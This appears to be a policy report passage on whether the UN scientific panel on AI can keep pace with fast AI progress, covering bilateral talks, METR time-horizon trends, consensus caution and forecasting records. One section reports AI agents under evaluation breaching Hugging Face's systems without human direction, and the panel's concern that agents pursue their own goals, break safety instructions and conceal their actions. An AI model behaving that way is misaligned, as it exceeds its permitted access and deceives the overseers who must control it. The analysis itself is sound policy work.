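For some purposes, bilateral talks work better than a meeting of all 193 UN members. The United States and China can warn each other about an incident within hours, speak more frankly in private, and discuss military systems that the UN bodies are not allowed to address. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two countries first cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving freely downloadable models.

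Small coalitions of other countries can also be useful. Chatham House recommends that some share computing power and that others agree on standards for marking AI-generated content or detecting fake images. It expects these coalitions to work best among countries outside the rivalry between the two leading countries. A company in one of the member countries could then have its system tested once and sell it in all of them.

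But private talks between two governments don't give anyone else evidence. If American and Chinese officials exchange test results and publish nothing, a health ministry in Kenya will learn nothing about the AI system its hospitals use. The two might also make agreements at other countries' expense. For example, they could decide that freely downloadable frontier models are too dangerous and stop their companies from releasing them. That might make both safer, but countries that had built services on such models would lose access to newer versions without having had a say.

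Small groups also depend heavily on who is in office. The Geneva channel ended when one administration left, and the present talks rely a good deal on the relationship between two presidents. Members of the UN panel are appointed until February 2029, and no single government can dismiss them, although the General Assembly could close the panel earlier.

Governments could therefore leave military AI and urgent incidents to direct talks and use a wider forum to compare civilian plans. The wider forum could start without the United States, though its results would be much less useful if they left out the country whose decisions affect the others most. Analysts could include it without Washington's permission, because many American laws, executive orders and budgets are public. American officials who thought the analysts had misread these documents would then have a reason to attend and correct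 the record.

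## Can a scientific body keep pace with AI?

A forum's evidence helps governments only if it is still correct when they read it. The United Nations describes its panel as "designed to move with the technology", but the panel's main report appears once a year, and AI can change a great deal in that time.

### The evidence dilemma

When the panel published its first report in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the world "cannot govern what it cannot understand". He also said that "the cost of waiting is rising" (Reuters, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, 2026). Governments therefore have reasons both to wait for better research and to act without it, which is the evidence dilemma that the panel's report describes.

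Suppose a government is deciding whether to require outside tests before a company releases a frontier AI system. If it acts now, the tests may miss dangerous abilities and delay useful products without making anyone safer. If it waits three years to learn which tests work, companies will release many systems without outside tests in the meantime. The case for acting early is strongest when the harm would be permanent and the rule would be easy to undo. A testing law can meet both conditions, because a parliament can repeal it but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Early action can also do lasting harm, for example if a poorer country bans a useful tool and its companies never catch up.

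The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", because better measurement can produce evidence sooner. Testers can keep their questions private so that developers don't train models on the answers. They can also test systems on practical tasks instead of quizzes, and monitor them after release. These tests are expensive, and few organisations have invested enough to build them. Monitoring is especially hard for downloadable models, because their makers cannot see how people use them.

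Some useful evidence exists but is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The UN panel cannot compel companies to share data, so working faster would not have given it this evidence.

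### How much changes between reports

Oweke writes that an IPCC assessment takes six to seven years and an IPBES assessment about three, and that these long cycles allow extensive review of drafts. The UN panel has to report every year.

METR's "time horizon", the measure behind the task lengths in the OECD's scenarios, roughly indicates how much AI changes in these intervals. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes in half its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

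Doubling every 3.6 months means about 3.3 doublings a year, or roughly a tenfold rise. If the trend continued, the best models would reach about 270 hours a year from now, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The panel's July report used an older estimate of one doubling every four to seven months.

| Interval | Example | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | At 4 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
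| 6 years | IPCC assessment | 1,000,000 times | 260,000 times | 1,200 times |
| 3 years | IPBES assessment | 1,000 times | 500 times | 35 times |
| 1 year | UN panel's annual report | 10 times | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 months | Preparing the panel's first report | 1.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |

The figures for six years rule out a six-year cycle for findings about what AI can do, even though they are not forecasts. A task a million times as long as 27 hours would take one person more than 13,000 years of full-time work, and either the trend or the measure will presumably break down long before that.

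The November estimate of 3.6 months is just below the panel's range, but the difference from four months matters little in practice. The slow end of the range, a doubling time of seven months, is more misleading. A ministry that planned for it would expect AI to handle tasks about three times as long after a year, while the November estimate implies tasks ten times as long.

#### What the measure leaves out

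The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. If the 3.6-month doubling time were off by 10 per cent, time horizons would grow between about eight and 13 times in a year. But if METR's estimates of how long people take to do the tasks were wrong by as much as individual people differ, every time horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, and a horizon estimated at 27 hours could really be anywhere from 12 to 62. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives an even wider range for an earlier model, whose estimated horizon of 12 hours had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 66.

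The measure also covers a narrow kind of work. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that other work may not have sped up as much. METR's November tests included some tasks that require judgement, such as designing a new evaluation of AI systems. Its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A tenfold rise in task length therefore doesn't mean AI is ten times as useful to a ministry, or ten times as dangerous.

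#### Delays outside the panel

The panel's yearly cycle is only one source of delay. Suppose researchers spend six months studying current AI systems, the panel publishes their finding six months later in its next report, and a parliament then takes a year to pass a law. Over those two years, at METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 100-fold. If the panel reported the finding immediately, the law would pass after 18 months, when the length would have grown about 32-fold.

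A faster panel would help, but most of the delay would remain. Governments could reduce it by writing laws that apply to any AI system with certain test results, so they do not need a new law for each generation.

The panel does not fully control its deadlines. An essay in Tech Policy Press points out that its reports have to be ready for the Global Dialogue, whose dates governments set. A discovery made just after one Dialogue may have to wait nearly a year for the next annual report, unless the panel covers it in a thematic brief.

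### The first thematic brief

The panel published its first brief on 21 September 2026. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, no human directed the individual steps of the breach.

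The most immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that pursue goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. It concluded that stopping this incident does not show that humans will keep control of more capable systems. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen. It reviewed how fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage serious risks, but made no recommendations.

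The panel also found that AI failures can cross borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every new pattern. This is a good argument for an international body, but it supports creating a shared system for reporting incidents at least as much as creating a panel to review research.

The brief came 26 days after OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The panel could work this quickly because others had already investigated. It relied on disclosures by the two companies, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research.

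The brief had much less review than an IPCC report. The United Nations press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), calls it an "advance unedited version" and mentions no outside reviewers. The release also nearly repeats a sentence within one quotation, which suggests some haste, perhaps because world leaders were gathering in New York that week. The panel plans to post updated versions and list the earlier ones, so readers will be able to see what it has corrected.

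Two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem with AI models. They thought it should have given more weight to making companies legally liable, and they objected to wording that attributes motives to software.

The criticism is partly fair. The brief discusses liability but dwells on the difficulties, such as proving what caused the harm. But the panel explained that it used words like "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour, and it did identify the lapse in cybersecurity. Outside reviewers could have raised most of these objections before publication, so that the panel could answer them in the text.

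### Does consensus make assessments too cautious?

Even a fast panel could mislead governments if its members softened their findings to reach agreement. Climate science offers some evidence that this happens. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. It openly excluded rapid changes in the flow of polar ice because it did not think published research allowed a reliable estimate, but anyone who saw only the numbers would have taken 59 centimetres as close to the worst case. Its next assessment, in 2013, included some of this ice loss and projected 26 to 82 centimetres for a similar period.

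In 2012, Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues compared the IPCC's earlier projections with measurements. Sea level had risen about 60 per cent faster than the central projection, while temperatures had followed the projections closely. A year later, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because they associate restraint with objectivity.

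The IPCC has also overstated risk. Its 2007 volume on impacts stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and in 2010 the IPCC admitted that this estimate was poorly substantiated. Together, these cases suggest that consensus produces caution mainly when evidence is thin and experts disagree about an extreme outcome.

Severe risks from AI fit that description. The panel noted in the September brief that some experts consider human extinction plausible, that others think it highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. This is accurate, but a minister could not learn from it how many experts hold each view or what evidence would change their minds.

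#### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasters who did not have to agree with one another also underestimated AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened.

| Who made the forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
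| Most forecasters | AI completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| More than 1,000 AI researchers | AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |

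Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public were the least accurate at predicting AI progress. AI experts did better but still underestimated its speed. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. Most forecasters have so far been right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

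AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict Todd's record. By September 2026, only one of its five settled predictions had come true, and the four failures included a prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But five is a very small number, and the site collects the "loudest" public predictions, which can be too early even if most forecasters' predictions are too late.

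Todd and the other forecasters were not bound by a consensus rule, so removing one would not have corrected their errors, but Todd's explanation suggests how a panel could repeat them. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration in AI would last, and Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Suppose half of a panel's members believed that task lengths doubled every seven months, and the other half believed they doubled every 3.6. If they compromised on 5.3 months, they would predict roughly fivefold growth in a year, which none of them expected. Governments would learn more from both estimates, threefold and tenfold, with the reasons for each.

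Quick revisions can be misleading too. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, after a new model reached about 12 hours, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. Yet METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the original forecast. METR had since introduced harder tasks, so the comparison is only rough, but it is a reason not to rewrite an assessment after every new result.

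### What faster reporting would cost

The panel has promised to make its July report a "living" report, updated during the year. Test scores and doubling times are easy to update because readers can check each number against its source. Conclusions are harder to update, since two governments might cite different versions in the same negotiation, and translators would have to keep up with every change. The panel could revise its figures every few months and change its conclusions only in the annual report.

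Recording disagreement would probably save time, because members would not have to negotiate wording that all of them could accept. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested that an advisory council could add dissenting footnotes to the annual report and, to win political support, change the wording by a two-thirds vote. Under such a rule, a few members could not block a text, as they can in the IPCC, but a large majority could still weaken it. Footnotes would also let a government that disliked a finding quote the one expert who rejected it. The panel could limit this by reporting how many of its members held each view.

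Probabilities would be more useful to governments than a statement that experts disagree. Engineers have estimated the chance of nuclear accidents since the 1970s by listing the ways a reactor can fail and calculating the probability of each. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* explains that this method is hard to apply to AI, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose system might fail. Experts also struggle to give well-calibrated probabilities.

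Even a rough estimate can be useful if the panel explains how new evidence would change it. Suppose the members put the chance that a certain training method produces deceptive agents at 20 per cent, or odds of one to four. An incident then occurs that is three times as likely if the method produces deceptive agents as if it does not. The odds become three to four, and the probability rises to 43 per cent. Members would probably disagree about the factor of three, but governments could see what they disagreed about. Broad ranges would be more honest than single figures, though officials could still quote whichever end supported the decision they preferred.

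Rapid briefs give up the most review, but the panel could restore some of it by sending drafts to outside experts for a week. At METR's rate, task lengths grow by about 5 per cent in that time, so the text would not become noticeably out of date. During an eight-week review like the IPCC's, task lengths would grow by more than 40 per cent. That delay is tolerable for an annual report but too long for a brief on a recent incident.

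Government approval would take even longer and can stall, as the IPCC's deadlock over its timetable shows. Without approval, governments can more easily ignore the panel's findings, and the panel's future depends on its reputation. A serious error in a hurried brief would help its opponents when the General Assembly considers whether to continue it, so the panel has strong reason to spend the extra week on review.
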